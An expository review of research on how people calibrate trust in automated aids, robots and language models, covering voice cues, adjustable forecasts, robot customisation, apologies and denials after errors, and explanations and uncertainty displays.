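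To measure calibration, the researchers compared how often each student accepted SAM's good advice and its bad advice:

$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A student who accepts good and bad advice equally often scores 0. One who accepts 85% of the good advice and 15% of the bad scores about 2, and one who accepts 99% and 1% scores 4.5.

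| Average result | Flat voice | Random tone | Informative tone | Camera lens | Humanoid picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How human SAM seemed | 0.93 | 1.65 | 2.02 | 1.56 | 1.46 |
| Trust questionnaire | 4.55 | 4.90 | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Calibration (*d′*) | 2.06 | 2.16 | 4.54 | 2.87 | 3.06 |
| Confidence in accepted advice (1 to 7) | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.79 | 5.17 | 5.36 |

(Each student had one voice and one picture, so the last two columns describe the same students as the first three.)

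The picture made no detectable difference to trust or calibration. Carter and colleagues report Bayes factors showing that the data for each measure were about four times as likely if the picture had no effect as if it had one. This is moderate evidence of no effect, far weaker than the evidence that the informative tone improved calibration.

Students thought the voice with the random tone sounded more human than the flat voice, but they were no better at telling SAM's good advice from its bad when they heard it. The informative tone therefore seems to have helped because of what it revealed about the advice. Students gave the informative voice higher trust ratings than the flat one, but the evidence that they trusted it more than the random one was inconclusive.

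Carter and colleagues explain the results with their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model. A person forms an expectation of how an aid will perform in the present conditions, then compares it with what the aid does. If the expectation was right, she becomes more confident that she can predict the aid, and if it was wrong, she becomes less confident and revises her understanding. In this model, trust is confidence that one can predict when the aid will fail, and reliability matters only because it helps with that prediction.

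A student who kept one running count for SAM would end with 48 successes and 48 failures, and trust of about 0.50 for every ship. A student who kept a separate count for each tone would have 48 successes when the voice only fell and 48 failures when it rose. She could then accept the good half of the advice and reject the rest, even though SAM was no more reliable. A face can change where a count starts, but it can't divide the count this way, because the face looks the same whether the advice is right or wrong.

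On the same theory, an unexpected failure should reduce trust more than an expected one. A human-like face may lead people to expect too much at first, but the effect should fade as they gain experience. The theory doesn't require a human voice. Carter and colleagues cite an experiment with a partly automated car in which a cartoon figure shrugged when the system was unsure. Drivers who saw it trusted the system more, calibrated their trust better and reacted faster.

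The theory's definition of trust is odd, however, because a broken clock is easy to predict but few people would say they trust it. The data also support the theory less clearly than Carter and colleagues suggest. They expected questionnaire scores, calibration and confidence to rise together, but confidence in accepted advice correlated only weakly with questionnaire scores (.20). They also expected only students with the informative voice to improve with practice. Calibration in that group rose from 3.16 over the first 16 ships to 3.85 over the last 16, but it also rose from 1.63 to 2.13 with the flat voice, and the overall analysis favoured similar rates of improvement in all the groups.

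The experiment was not a strong test of appearance. Students who saw the humanoid picture did not rate SAM as more human than those who saw the lens. Another 17 people, who were shown both pictures, did find the humanoid more human-like, so people may notice the difference only when they see the pictures side by side. Every version of SAM also had a man's name and voice, so the picture may have added little to how human it seemed.

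SAM's informative tone was also never wrong, because the researchers knew the right answers and recorded the voice to match. A real aid has to estimate its own uncertainty. If its tone matched the truth for only 80% of the ships, a student who relied on tone alone would accept 80% of the good advice and 20% of the bad, which gives a *d′* of about 1.7. That is worse than the 2.06 that students achieved with the flat voice by using their own eyes.

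## Models and robots that users may alter

The students who worked with SAM had no say in its voice or picture, but many systems let their users change more. A driver can drag the route her navigation app proposes onto another street, or give the app a name and a new voice. Both are customisation, but only the first affects where she drives. Control over a system's output gives people a chance to correct its errors. Choosing its looks or character may make the system feel like theirs, but does not change how reliable it is.

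### Adjusting an imperfect forecast

People often abandon a model after seeing it err, even when the alternative is a worse forecaster. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could alter its forecasts. Participants forecast how high real American students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and everyone learned that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making 20 forecasts, most participants chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves, and their bonus depended on how accurate the resulting forecasts were.

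Study 1 had 288 participants in a university laboratory, and Study 2 had 816 online. The researchers varied how much participants who chose the model could change its forecasts.

| Study | Changes allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 32% | – |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 4.7 |
| 1 | Any amount, on 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 |
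| 2 | None | 47% | – |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 71% | 5.0 |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles on every forecast | 71% | 2.6 |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles on every forecast | 68% | 1.3 |

People were much more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. Under the smallest limit tested, 2 percentiles, someone who moved every forecast as far as allowed, always in the right direction, could cut the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5. People therefore seem to have wanted some say in the result, however small, more than the power to fix the model's mistakes. Limits below 2 percentiles may not have the same effect, since the researchers did not test them.

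In both studies, people who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts and earned more, mainly because more of them used it. A fourth group in Study 1 did not have to choose whether to use the model. They saw its forecast for each student and could change it as much as they liked. They changed it by 8.2 percentiles on average, while people who forecast without seeing it ended up 18.7 percentiles away from it, so seeing the model's forecast probably drew people towards it.

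Letting people adjust forecasts also makes them more willing to use another person's. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered people the forecasts of either the model or an earlier participant. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person from 21% to 41%. The two increases were about equal, so adjustment probably doesn't work by removing a dislike specific to machines.

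The main result also held in a different task. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. Demand averaged 190 bicycles, and the model was off by about 80. When people could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use it, compared with 51% when they could not. Their average error was also lower, at 110 bicycles instead of 128. Showing some participants graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day made no significant difference to their choice.

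### Whether confidence survived the errors

All of these people knew that the model was imperfect, but they had not yet used it and seen how well it did. Study 3 by Dietvorst and colleagues came closer to testing what happens after a failure. Online, 818 people each made ten forecasts. Half had to accept the model's figures, a quarter could adjust each figure by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change the figures freely. They then learned their average error and their earnings, and chose a method for ten more forecasts.

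In every group, more than 80% chose to keep using the model in some way, and most of them wanted to combine its forecasts with their own judgement. Among people who had been able to adjust the forecasts in the first round, 30% now chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept them. People therefore remained willing to use the model after learning of its errors, at least when they could still adjust it.

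It is less clear whether people who could adjust the model stayed confident in it after it erred. Before the feedback, they were more satisfied with their method than people who could not, but not significantly more confident in it. An earlier draft by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, states that adjusting the algorithm kept people from losing confidence in it after it erred. The published version does not repeat this. It leaves out the ratings people gave just after the feedback, because by then they were also comparing their method with two others, which could have changed their answers.

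At the end of the second round, people who had been able to adjust the model from the start had more confidence in it, relative to their confidence in themselves, than the others did. This is weak evidence that control protects trust, because the people who had been forced to accept the model's figures had made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so had less chance to learn how bad they were at forecasting.

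The feedback in Study 3 was also vaguer than in the 2015 experiments, where people saw each of the model's forecasts next to the true answer. Participants in Study 3 saw only one average error for the whole round. If they had adjusted the forecasts, that figure combined the model's error with their own, and they could not easily tell how much was theirs.

### Feeling that a robot is one's own

Choosing a robot's looks can't reduce its errors, so any effect on trust must have another cause. One possible cause is *psychological ownership*, the feeling that something is one's own, whoever legally owns it. This feeling grows when people control a thing, know it well, and put time and effort into it. People also tend to value things more because they own them, which economists call the endowment effect. Someone who has decorated a robot may therefore think better of it.

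In 2022, Lacroix and colleagues tested this by comparing people who customised a robot a lot, a little or not at all. Customising increased both psychological ownership and trust, and the researchers concluded that ownership mediated the effect on trust. That conclusion needs several steps. Customising must first raise ownership. Then, among people who customised to the same degree, those who feel more ownership must also trust the robot more. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that passes through ownership:

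$$\text{total effect on trust} = (a \times b) + c'$$

Here $a$ is the increase in ownership that customising causes, $b$ is the extra trust that goes with each point of ownership, and $c'$ is any effect of customising on trust that does not come through ownership. Suppose, for example, that customising raises ownership by 1 point, each point of ownership goes with 0.3 points of trust, and customising raises trust by 0.4 points in total. Ownership then accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4 points, and the remaining 0.1 is $c'$.

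The weakest part of the argument is $b$, because researchers can't assign people a feeling of ownership, just as they couldn't assign how human the self-driving car seemed. Someone who simply likes the robot may both feel that it is hers and trust it. The reported results also concern trust in general, not how trust changes after the robot makes a mistake.

### A decorated robot that gave random advice

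In an experiment in Bristol, Ahmed, Giuliani and colleagues (2024) found that customising a robot increased people's sense of ownership but not their trust in it. For *Customisation’s impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots*, they asked 62 people to customise NAO, a small humanoid robot, by naming it, setting the pitch and speed of its voice, choosing the colour of its lights, and adding stickers and 3D-printed parts. The robot then appeared to lose its connection and shut down. Half of the participants got their own robot back, and the other half got a plain replacement.

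Each person then played a game of inflating balloons on a screen. Every pump earned more points but could burst the balloon and lose them all. After 30 balloons alone, participants played 30 more with the robot. When asked, it advised them either to keep pumping or to collect their points. Its advice was random, but participants believed that it had learned from watching them play.

People who kept their own robot scored 3.97 out of 7 for ownership, against 2.85 for those with the replacement. But they did not take significantly more or fewer risks. The two groups also seemed to follow the robot's advice about equally often, though the researchers compared this by eye because the data did not suit the usual tests. Both groups rated the robot almost identically for likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. The only difference in behaviour was that people with a customised robot took longer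 to decide after it advised them to collect their points, which Ahmed and colleagues interpret as more careful thought.

This looks like evidence against the idea that ownership raises trust, but the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 31 people in each group, the result is compatible with a true difference in trust of up to about half a standard deviation. The comparison was also unusual, because the people with the plain robot had customised one too and then lost it. Those who kept their own robot were relying on the machine that had just broken down, while the others had a new one, so trust lost through the breakdown could have offset any trust gained through ownership.

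Every participant in the Bristol experiment saw the shutdown and received random advice. Without a group whose robot worked properly, the researchers could not measure how much these failures reduced trust, or whether customising the robot made the loss smaller. Many participants may not have noticed that the advice was bad. In interviews, 42% thought the robot's predictions were accurate and another 27% thought they were partly accurate.

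### Sliders for a robot's personality

Customising a robot may also change how far people see it as an agent. Lacroix and colleagues predicted that people would find a robot less human the more they customised it, and the amount of customisation did affect how much agency people saw in the robot. One plausible reason, given by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Customizing Robot Personality*, is that people who set a robot's behaviour may start to see it as a tool they control rather than an agent with its own character.

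In a test in Chicago, 79 museum visitors planned a social event with a robot, either the humanoid NAO or a TurtleBot, a small wheeled platform with a mechanical arm. About half of the visitors could set five of the robot's personality traits to low, middle or high, deciding for example how talkative it was. For the other visitors, all five traits stayed in the middle.

People saw the humanoid as much less of a social being when they could set its personality. Its average score for qualities such as social intelligence and emotional capability was 3.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 when they could not. The TurtleBot's score did not change significantly. People rated customisable robots of both kinds as less authentic, and one person who had a humanoid wrote that "it felt odd deciding how the robot would interact with me".

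Rapport, meaning how well people felt they got on with the robot, followed a different pattern. Setting the TurtleBot's personality raised rapport from 4.72 to 6.05, but setting the humanoid's made no significant difference. Several people said they had used the settings to make the TurtleBot more human. Personality settings may therefore help people get on with a plain machine, but they could make a humanoid seem fake.

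The customised robots also behaved differently, so the act of choosing may not be the whole explanation. Most had at least one trait set away from the middle, and an unusually talkative or anxious robot may seem less authentic whoever chose its personality. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by having a second person, who had not chosen the personality, interact with each customised robot.

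The Chicago study staged no robot failures and did not measure trust, so it is only indirectly relevant to failure. If human-like behaviour raises expectations, and a customised humanoid seems less human, its mistakes might disappoint people less. But greater rapport with a plain robot might make people more patient with it. The ratings don't establish either possibility, and they showed no significant differences in how warm or competent the robots seemed.

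### Trust in an AI one has trained

Training a system gives users some control over its output and a reason to feel that the system is theirs. In *Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership* (Dalangin, Gordon and Roy, 2024), about 350 people trained an AI to play Tetris. After each move, they could press one key to encourage the AI or another to discourage it. The researchers had already built in most of what the AI needed, so that ordinary users could train it in 20 minutes without ruining it.

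They measured the change in trust by asking people to rate, on a five-point scale, how trustworthy they found AI beforehand and how trustworthy they found their own AI afterwards. In the normal game, trust rose by 1.24 points among people who said they would rather use their own AI than a ready-trained one, and by 0.53 among the rest. The increase was not detectably related to how well the person's AI played.

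That is worrying for calibration, since a user who trusts a system because she trained it should also care whether the training worked. But the researchers had deliberately limited how much the AIs could differ, which makes any link between trust and performance harder to find. Participants also trained an AI for a harder, sideways version of the game, for which its built-in knowledge was poorly suited. Among people who preferred their own AI, trust rose less than it had with the easier version (by 0.70 points), and among the others it fell by 0.41 points. People may have noticed that this AI was worse, even if they couldn't rank their own against other people's.

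Preferring one's own AI is also only a rough measure of feeling ownership of it. People may prefer the AI they trained because they trust it, rather than trusting it because they feel it is theirs. Every participant trained an AI, so the study can't show that training raised trust more than watching a finished AI would have.

The same concern arises with AI that people use for company or emotional support. In *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), people who had customised such an AI reported a greater sense of control, and some felt more attached to it. The researchers speculate that this could inflate trust, especially if users take the changes as a sign that the AI is more reliable or truthful. *Generative Confidants* (2026) makes the related point that familiarity can feel like trust even when a person has never considered whether depending on the AI is worth the risk.

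### More patience or more self-blame

Ownership could reduce the loss of trust after a failure because people are more patient with something that feels like theirs. Control over the output could also reduce it, because users would put some of the blame on themselves. For example, a driver has reason to blame herself for a delay if she dragged the app's route onto a busy street, but not if she only chose the app's voice.

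Accepting part of the blame and making allowances for an app are hard to tell apart because both can reduce the loss of trust by the same amount. In the running count, after 9 successes and 1 failure, one bad route lowered the driver's trust from 0.90 to 0.69. If she had altered the route herself and accepted half of the blame, the failure would have added 1.5 to the count against the app instead of 3, and her trust would have fallen to 9/11.5, or 0.78. Her trust could also have fallen to 0.78 if she had made allowances for the app because she named it.

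The two drivers would give the same trust ratings, but their trust would not be equally well calibrated. The driver who altered the route is right to blame the app less if her change caused half of the problem. The driver who is merely fond of her app is ignoring evidence about how good it is.

A direct test would compare people who can customise a system with people who can't, let only some people in each group see it fail, and measure trust before and after. Few experiments come close to this. In the conference poster *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, Kilburn and Jackson (2025) reported a study of customisable decision aids that took account of people's experience with them. Experience reduced trust, and customisability had no significant effect. This doesn't support the idea that customising protects trust, but the reported result concerns the level of trust, whereas greater patience would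 show up as a smaller fall in trust among people who could customise the aid.

In Study 3 by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had adjusted the model's forecasts came to rate the model more highly relative to themselves. This fits the idea of self-blame slightly better, but nobody asked the participants whom they blamed for the errors.

### When more use makes decisions worse

Researchers have tried many other ways of getting people to use algorithms. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. On average, the interventions had a positive effect of 0.23, which is small by convention. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with a medium effect of 0.55. The researchers recommend further tests of two such changes: telling people how many others found the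 algorithm useful, and presenting the task as more objective.

These results show that interventions can make people less averse to algorithms, but not that people then make better decisions. Neither of the recommended changes makes an algorithm more accurate, and both could encourage people to use a bad one. Letting users adjust a forecast can improve it if they have information the model lacks, but in these experiments their adjustments more often made a good forecast slightly worse.

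A calculation with round numbers, close to those in the maths-test studies, shows when the trade is worth making. Suppose the model is off by 18 percentiles and people on their own are off by 24. If 47% use the model, the average error is

$$0.47 \times 18 + 0.53 \times 24 \approx 21.2.$$

If the right to adjust raises the share to 71% and the adjustments do no harm, the average error falls to

$$0.71 \times 18 + 0.29 \times 24 \approx 19.7.$$

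In this example, the gain disappears if adjusting the model makes its users about 2 percentiles less accurate. In the second round of Study 3, people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2 percentiles, and those who could adjust it by at most 10 were off by 17.9. People who changed it freely were off by 20.3, which would eliminate the gain. Participants chose their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But people offered the limited method also did better overall than people offered the unlimited one.

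The calculation also explains why more use went with less accuracy in a Zurich experiment. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people the same maths-test task but let them choose between forecasts from the model and from another person. Participants knew that both were equally accurate on average. When they had to submit the forecast unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them change it raised this by 7 percentage points. Choosing the model more often couldn't improve accuracy because the alternative was just as good, so only the adjustments made a difference, and they raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

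The participants also failed to single out the worst forecasts for correction. They changed 60% of the forecasts that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the rest. When they changed one of the worst forecasts, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the others. Sele and Chugunova gave no feedback during the task, so participants could not learn which forecasts needed correcting.

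The participants also had the same facts as the model, so they had little to warn them when its forecast for a student was far off. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that when people have information the model lacks, larger adjustments may improve accuracy and a tight limit may not help. For example, a rule that stopped drivers from moving a route by more than one street would prevent many bad detours, but it would also restrict a driver who can see that the road ahead is closed.

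## Robots that apologise, explain or promise after a mistake

Besides letting people alter a system's output, designers can program it to say something after an error. A navigation app that has sent a driver down a closed road could apologise, explain what went wrong or promise a better route next time. Researchers call this *trust repair*. The message changes only what the driver believes about the app, not the faulty map. It therefore helps a driver who has become too suspicious of the app but misleads one who hasn't.

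### Ten boxes and three mistakes

Much of the evidence comes from a virtual warehouse at the University of Michigan, described in *Having the Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022). A robot picks boxes from a pile, and a participant checks each box's serial number against one on a monitor. If the participant approves the box, the robot puts it on a conveyor belt. Each correct box on the belt adds a point, and each wrong one subtracts a point. The robot brings ten boxes, and the third, sixth and ninth are wrong.

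After each mistake, the robot gives a message in speech and on the screen. Each participant always gets the same type of message, which is an apology ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"), a promise ("I'll do better next time and get the right box"), an explanation ("I see, that was the wrong serial number") or a denial, in which the robot claims that it picked the right box and that "something else must have gone wrong". In a control group, the robot stays silent.

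The main experiment comparing apologies, explanations, promises and denials is Esterwood and Robert's *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023). It had 240 participants, according to *Robot* (2023), a press release from the University of Michigan School of Information. After three mistakes, none of the four messages had fully restored participants' view of the robot as trustworthy. Denials did worst on every measure. The other three worked about equally well, restoring participants' belief that the robot meant well but not their belief in its ability or integrity.

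The low ratings for ability are reasonable, because a robot that brings the wrong box three times in ten is worse at its job than a newcomer would expect, and no message changes that. The robot never made a fourth mistake, so the experiment can't show whether people forgive two mistakes and then stop, as the title suggests. In another version of the warehouse, with 400 people, one robot made the three mistakes and said nothing about them, and another made none. Trust in the silent robot fell significantly at all three mistakes compared with trust in the faultless one, so people kept reacting to new errors.

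The effect of a message also depends on who hears it. In the 2022 experiment, which had 100 participants, people's attitude to working with robots influenced how well the messages worked, especially for promises and after the second mistake. Esterwood and Robert had predicted that a promise would work well on people who like robots, because it lets them keep their good opinion. However, at most 25 people heard each message, which is few for tracking the influence of attitude across three mistakes.

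Results from other laboratories are just as mixed. Esterwood and Robert count seven earlier studies of apologies by robots. Three found that the apologies repaired trust, three found no effect, and one found that they made matters worse. They later combined 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants, that had compared some message with none. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was small. Esterwood called it too small to be "practically meaningful".

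### What a message implies about the cause

Attribution theory, the study in psychology of how people explain events, suggests why an apology, explanation or promise might work. An error is a weaker sign of future errors if its cause lies outside the robot or has gone away. Trust also depends on whether the robot lacked skill or acted as intended. A driver whose app sends her down a closed road has no reason to trust it less if she blames a fallen tree, but she should expect more trouble if she blames an old map. If she learns that the app's company sends drivers past shops that pay it, she may still think the app is good at finding routes but stop believing that it finds them for her benefit.

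The messages in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) show how wording can change the apparent cause of a mistake. After a wrong delivery, the robot might say that it "mixed up the room numbers", which attributes the mistake to the robot without suggesting that the problem has been fixed. A longer version says that the cameras were smudged and that a staff member has cleaned the lens, so the cause seems temporary. In a denial, the robot blames the room information that someone gave it.

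A denial should work well if people believe it, because it clears the robot of blame. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from an experiment by Bai and Chen. When a robot strayed from a person's directions, trust recovered most if it blamed outside factors and least if it admitted a failure of integrity. The warehouse denials probably failed because participants could compare the two serial numbers and see that the robot was wrong, which gave them reason to think it dishonest as well as careless. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that denying a mistake can be worse than saying nothing, and Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found in *Would You Trust Me Now?* that a denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or an offer of compensation.

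The warehouse robot's explanation, "I see, that was the wrong serial number", told participants what had gone wrong, which they had just seen, but not why. The experiments are therefore a weak test of explanations that name a cause.

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues tested two explanations for a failure in a simulated military mission. A human or robot partner led the participant along a route and failed to warn of a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the faster, riskier route for the sake of the mission. The first explanation restored ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second restored only ratings of ability. Participants reacted the same way to the human and the robot.

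Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, the dissertation that includes this work, adds that ratings of benevolence fell even further after the partner admitted its choice. That seems reasonable, because participants had learned that their partner would put the mission before their safety, and they should expect it to do so again. The full recovery after the robot instead blamed an underperforming sensor is harder to justify, because the robot may miss the next hazard too unless somebody replaces the sensor.

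An error can also leave users with a false belief, which the system can correct. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) tested this with a social chatbot called Drew. People gave up the false belief just as readily whether the correction came from Drew, a web page or another chatbot, but only Drew's own correction preserved its credibility. When Drew corrected itself, participants tended to see the error as an honest mistake made with incomplete information, though some still trusted Drew a little less than before. Unlike an apology, a correction gives the user better information, so the trust it preserves is based partly on performance.

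### An apology from something without feelings

An apology normally expresses regret, and many people doubt that a robot can regret anything. Esterwood and Robert examined this in the warehouse experiment with 400 people. Before the ten boxes, participants rated how far the robot could have experiences such as joy or fear, and how far it could plan and control itself. Later, 80 people heard apologies, 80 heard denials and 80 heard promises. (The other 160 worked with the silent robot or the faultless one.)

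Apologies and denials worked better among people who attributed more feelings to the robot. For them, both kept working after repeated mistakes, contrary to the result of *Three Strikes*. How well promises worked did not depend significantly on whether people thought the robot had feelings, and belief in the robot's capacity to plan made no detectable difference to how well any of the messages worked. The researchers suggest that people who think a robot has feelings also find it more sincere.

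The researchers did not assign participants their beliefs about the robot's feelings, so the result has the same weakness as the analysis of how human a self-driving car seemed. People who believe robots have feelings may be slower to lose trust in them, whatever the robot says. The different result for promises is evidence against this explanation. A comparison with the silent robot would have tested it better, but the researchers used that group only to check that the mistakes lowered trust. They also replaced 296 people who failed attention checks.

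A designer could use this finding to make apologies more effective by encouraging people to think that a robot has feelings. Esterwood and Robert acknowledge that this may be deceptive, and that a repair message can lead people to trust a robot that can't do the job.

Expressing regret has helped restore trust in some experiments. In one of Kox's military games, an AI partner failed to warn participants of an approaching enemy. Trust recovered significantly only if the partner said it was sorry, and it recovered more if the partner also explained the failure. In a later game, an apology with an explanation helped civilians regain trust in a small drone but had no such effect on soldiers. Some of the soldiers told Kox that people in the Dutch military may say "I was wrong" but hardly ever say "I am sorry". The effect of an apology may therefore depend as much on a group's norms about apologising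 as on its beliefs about machines.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested an apology from a real four-legged robot. The robot fetched bricks for 30 people building a small wall and counted the bricks left in storage. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery came from ratings of how the robot communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. All participants received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it.

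*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users mostly preferred apologies that included an explanation, but disagreed about the right apology when a chatbot had invented facts. The apology users prefer may not be the one that best matches their trust to the chatbot's reliability.

### When a robot refuses an instruction

A robot's good decision sometimes looks like a failure because the user can't see the reason for it. Webb and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot didn't come when a player called, because it was helping someone else out of the building. Half of the players received the message "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. It returned after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

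| Average trust (1 to 10) | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but players who had heard it later regained nearly all the trust they had lost, while the others regained about half. This delay may partly explain the poor results in the warehouse. In the 2022 and 400-person experiments there, participants rated their trust just after each message and the next mistake came three boxes later, so a message that needs time to work would have had little chance to help.

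However, the evidence for this benefit is weaker than it looks. Players also filled in a longer questionnaire before and after the game, and their scores fell by 5.8 points out of 100 with the explanation and 6.4 without it. These falls are almost the same size, although Webb and colleagues point out that only the second was statistically significant. Each group had 19 players, so the difference in the ratings during the game needs to be replicated.

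In this case, players were justified in regaining trust in the robot. Those who heard only "I'm busy" could wrongly suspect it of neglecting the team. The explanation corrected that belief, and players also learned from it that the robot might be busy again when someone was in danger.

Kox found something similar when a robot on a scouting mission left the planned route because a river had dried up and opened a faster one. Trust held steady among people who had received regular updates and an explanation for the change, but fell among those who had not. The updates did not make people feel they had more work.

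### Excuses, reasons and warnings

The word "explanation" covers different kinds of message. After sending the driver into a closed road, the navigation app could give an *excuse* for that error ("The map was out of date"), a *reason* for the route now on the screen ("This route is four minutes faster"), or a *warning* about when errors are likely ("Roadworks often make my routes through this town wrong").

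The driver needs to know which of the next routes to doubt. Suppose that 20 of the app's next 100 routes will be bad. The excuse leaves her expecting trouble on any of them, with a chance of 20% each time. But suppose the app marks 30 routes as doubtful, and these include 15 of the bad ones. The chance of a bad route is then

$$\frac{15}{30} = 50\% \text{ if marked}, \qquad \frac{5}{70} \approx 7\% \text{ if unmarked}.$$

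She can follow the unmarked routes and check the marked ones, although the app is no more accurate than before. If the app marked routes at random, both figures would be 20% and the marks would be useless.

An excuse can warn the user if it names a cause she can recognise next time. "The map was out of date" helps if she knows which roads have changed. A reason can also help if she can check it. If a navigation app's reason for a route is that it avoids the bridge, but she can see that the route crosses it, she has found an error. If she can't check the reason, it may only make the route sound well considered.

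Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that knowing why an automated aid might err made people trust it and rely on it more, even when it didn't deserve their trust. Students used the aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. They thought well of it at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they knew why it might err.

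So the same explanation corrected an over-reaction in one case and produced overtrust in the other. It probably made the errors less alarming, since a mistake with a known cause seems less like a sign of general incompetence. But to use the aid well, the students also needed to know how often that cause occurred and on which slides. Carter and colleagues' ship-spotting aid, which signalled doubt through its tone of voice, came closer to giving people that information.

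A stated level of certainty can work as a warning too. In Kox's game with the drone, some participants heard that a building was clear, and others heard that it was clear "with 80% certainty". Both civilians and soldiers trusted the drone more when it stated its certainty. Among civilians, trust also fell less when the drone then missed a hazard. This smaller loss is sensible, since a drone that is right 80% of the time will be wrong about one building in five. But higher trust before the error does not show that participants judged the drone better, and a drone that gave the same figure for every building would not help anyone tell safe buildings from dangerous ones.

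### Explanations and uncertainty from language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give reasons that support their answers but don't necessarily describe how the model reached them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these explanations affect people's judgement. In the experiment, 308 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question they saw a model's answer, which was right half of the time, either alone or with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

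| Average result | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Confidence in final answer when the model was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence in final answer when the model was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, and more confident in themselves, whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources also raised people's confidence, but they led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

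Half of the model's answers were right, and people's overall accuracy rose from 44.5% with the answer alone to 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources. (A coin toss would have scored 50%, but the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, and participants found the wrong answers more plausible.) Explanations helped a little overall because they made people agree with the model more often, which raised accuracy by 11 points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If those figures held for a model that is right 90% of the time, explanations would raise overall accuracy by about 9 points but make the remaining errors harder to catch.

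An explanation did help when it exposed the error. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, so the true share is about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

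Sources can work the same way, but only for people who read them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can also raise trust when they support an answer poorly.

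Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested warnings instead of reasons. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw an uncertainty score for each answer, and a third saw a score for each step in the argument. A fourth saw red shading on the words the model was least certain about. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

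| Average result | No uncertainty shown | One score | Score per step | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Confidence in the model's answer (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Right final answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Stated uncertainty did not significantly change people's accuracy, their confidence in the system's answers, or the trust in the system they reported at the end. However, shading words to mark doubt made people agree with the model more. Scores for each step made people less sure of their own answers. The scores should have sent people to other sources, but they reduced the estimated chance of opening a link from 56% to 32%. One participant in that group saw no need to check because the tool had summarised "all key information".

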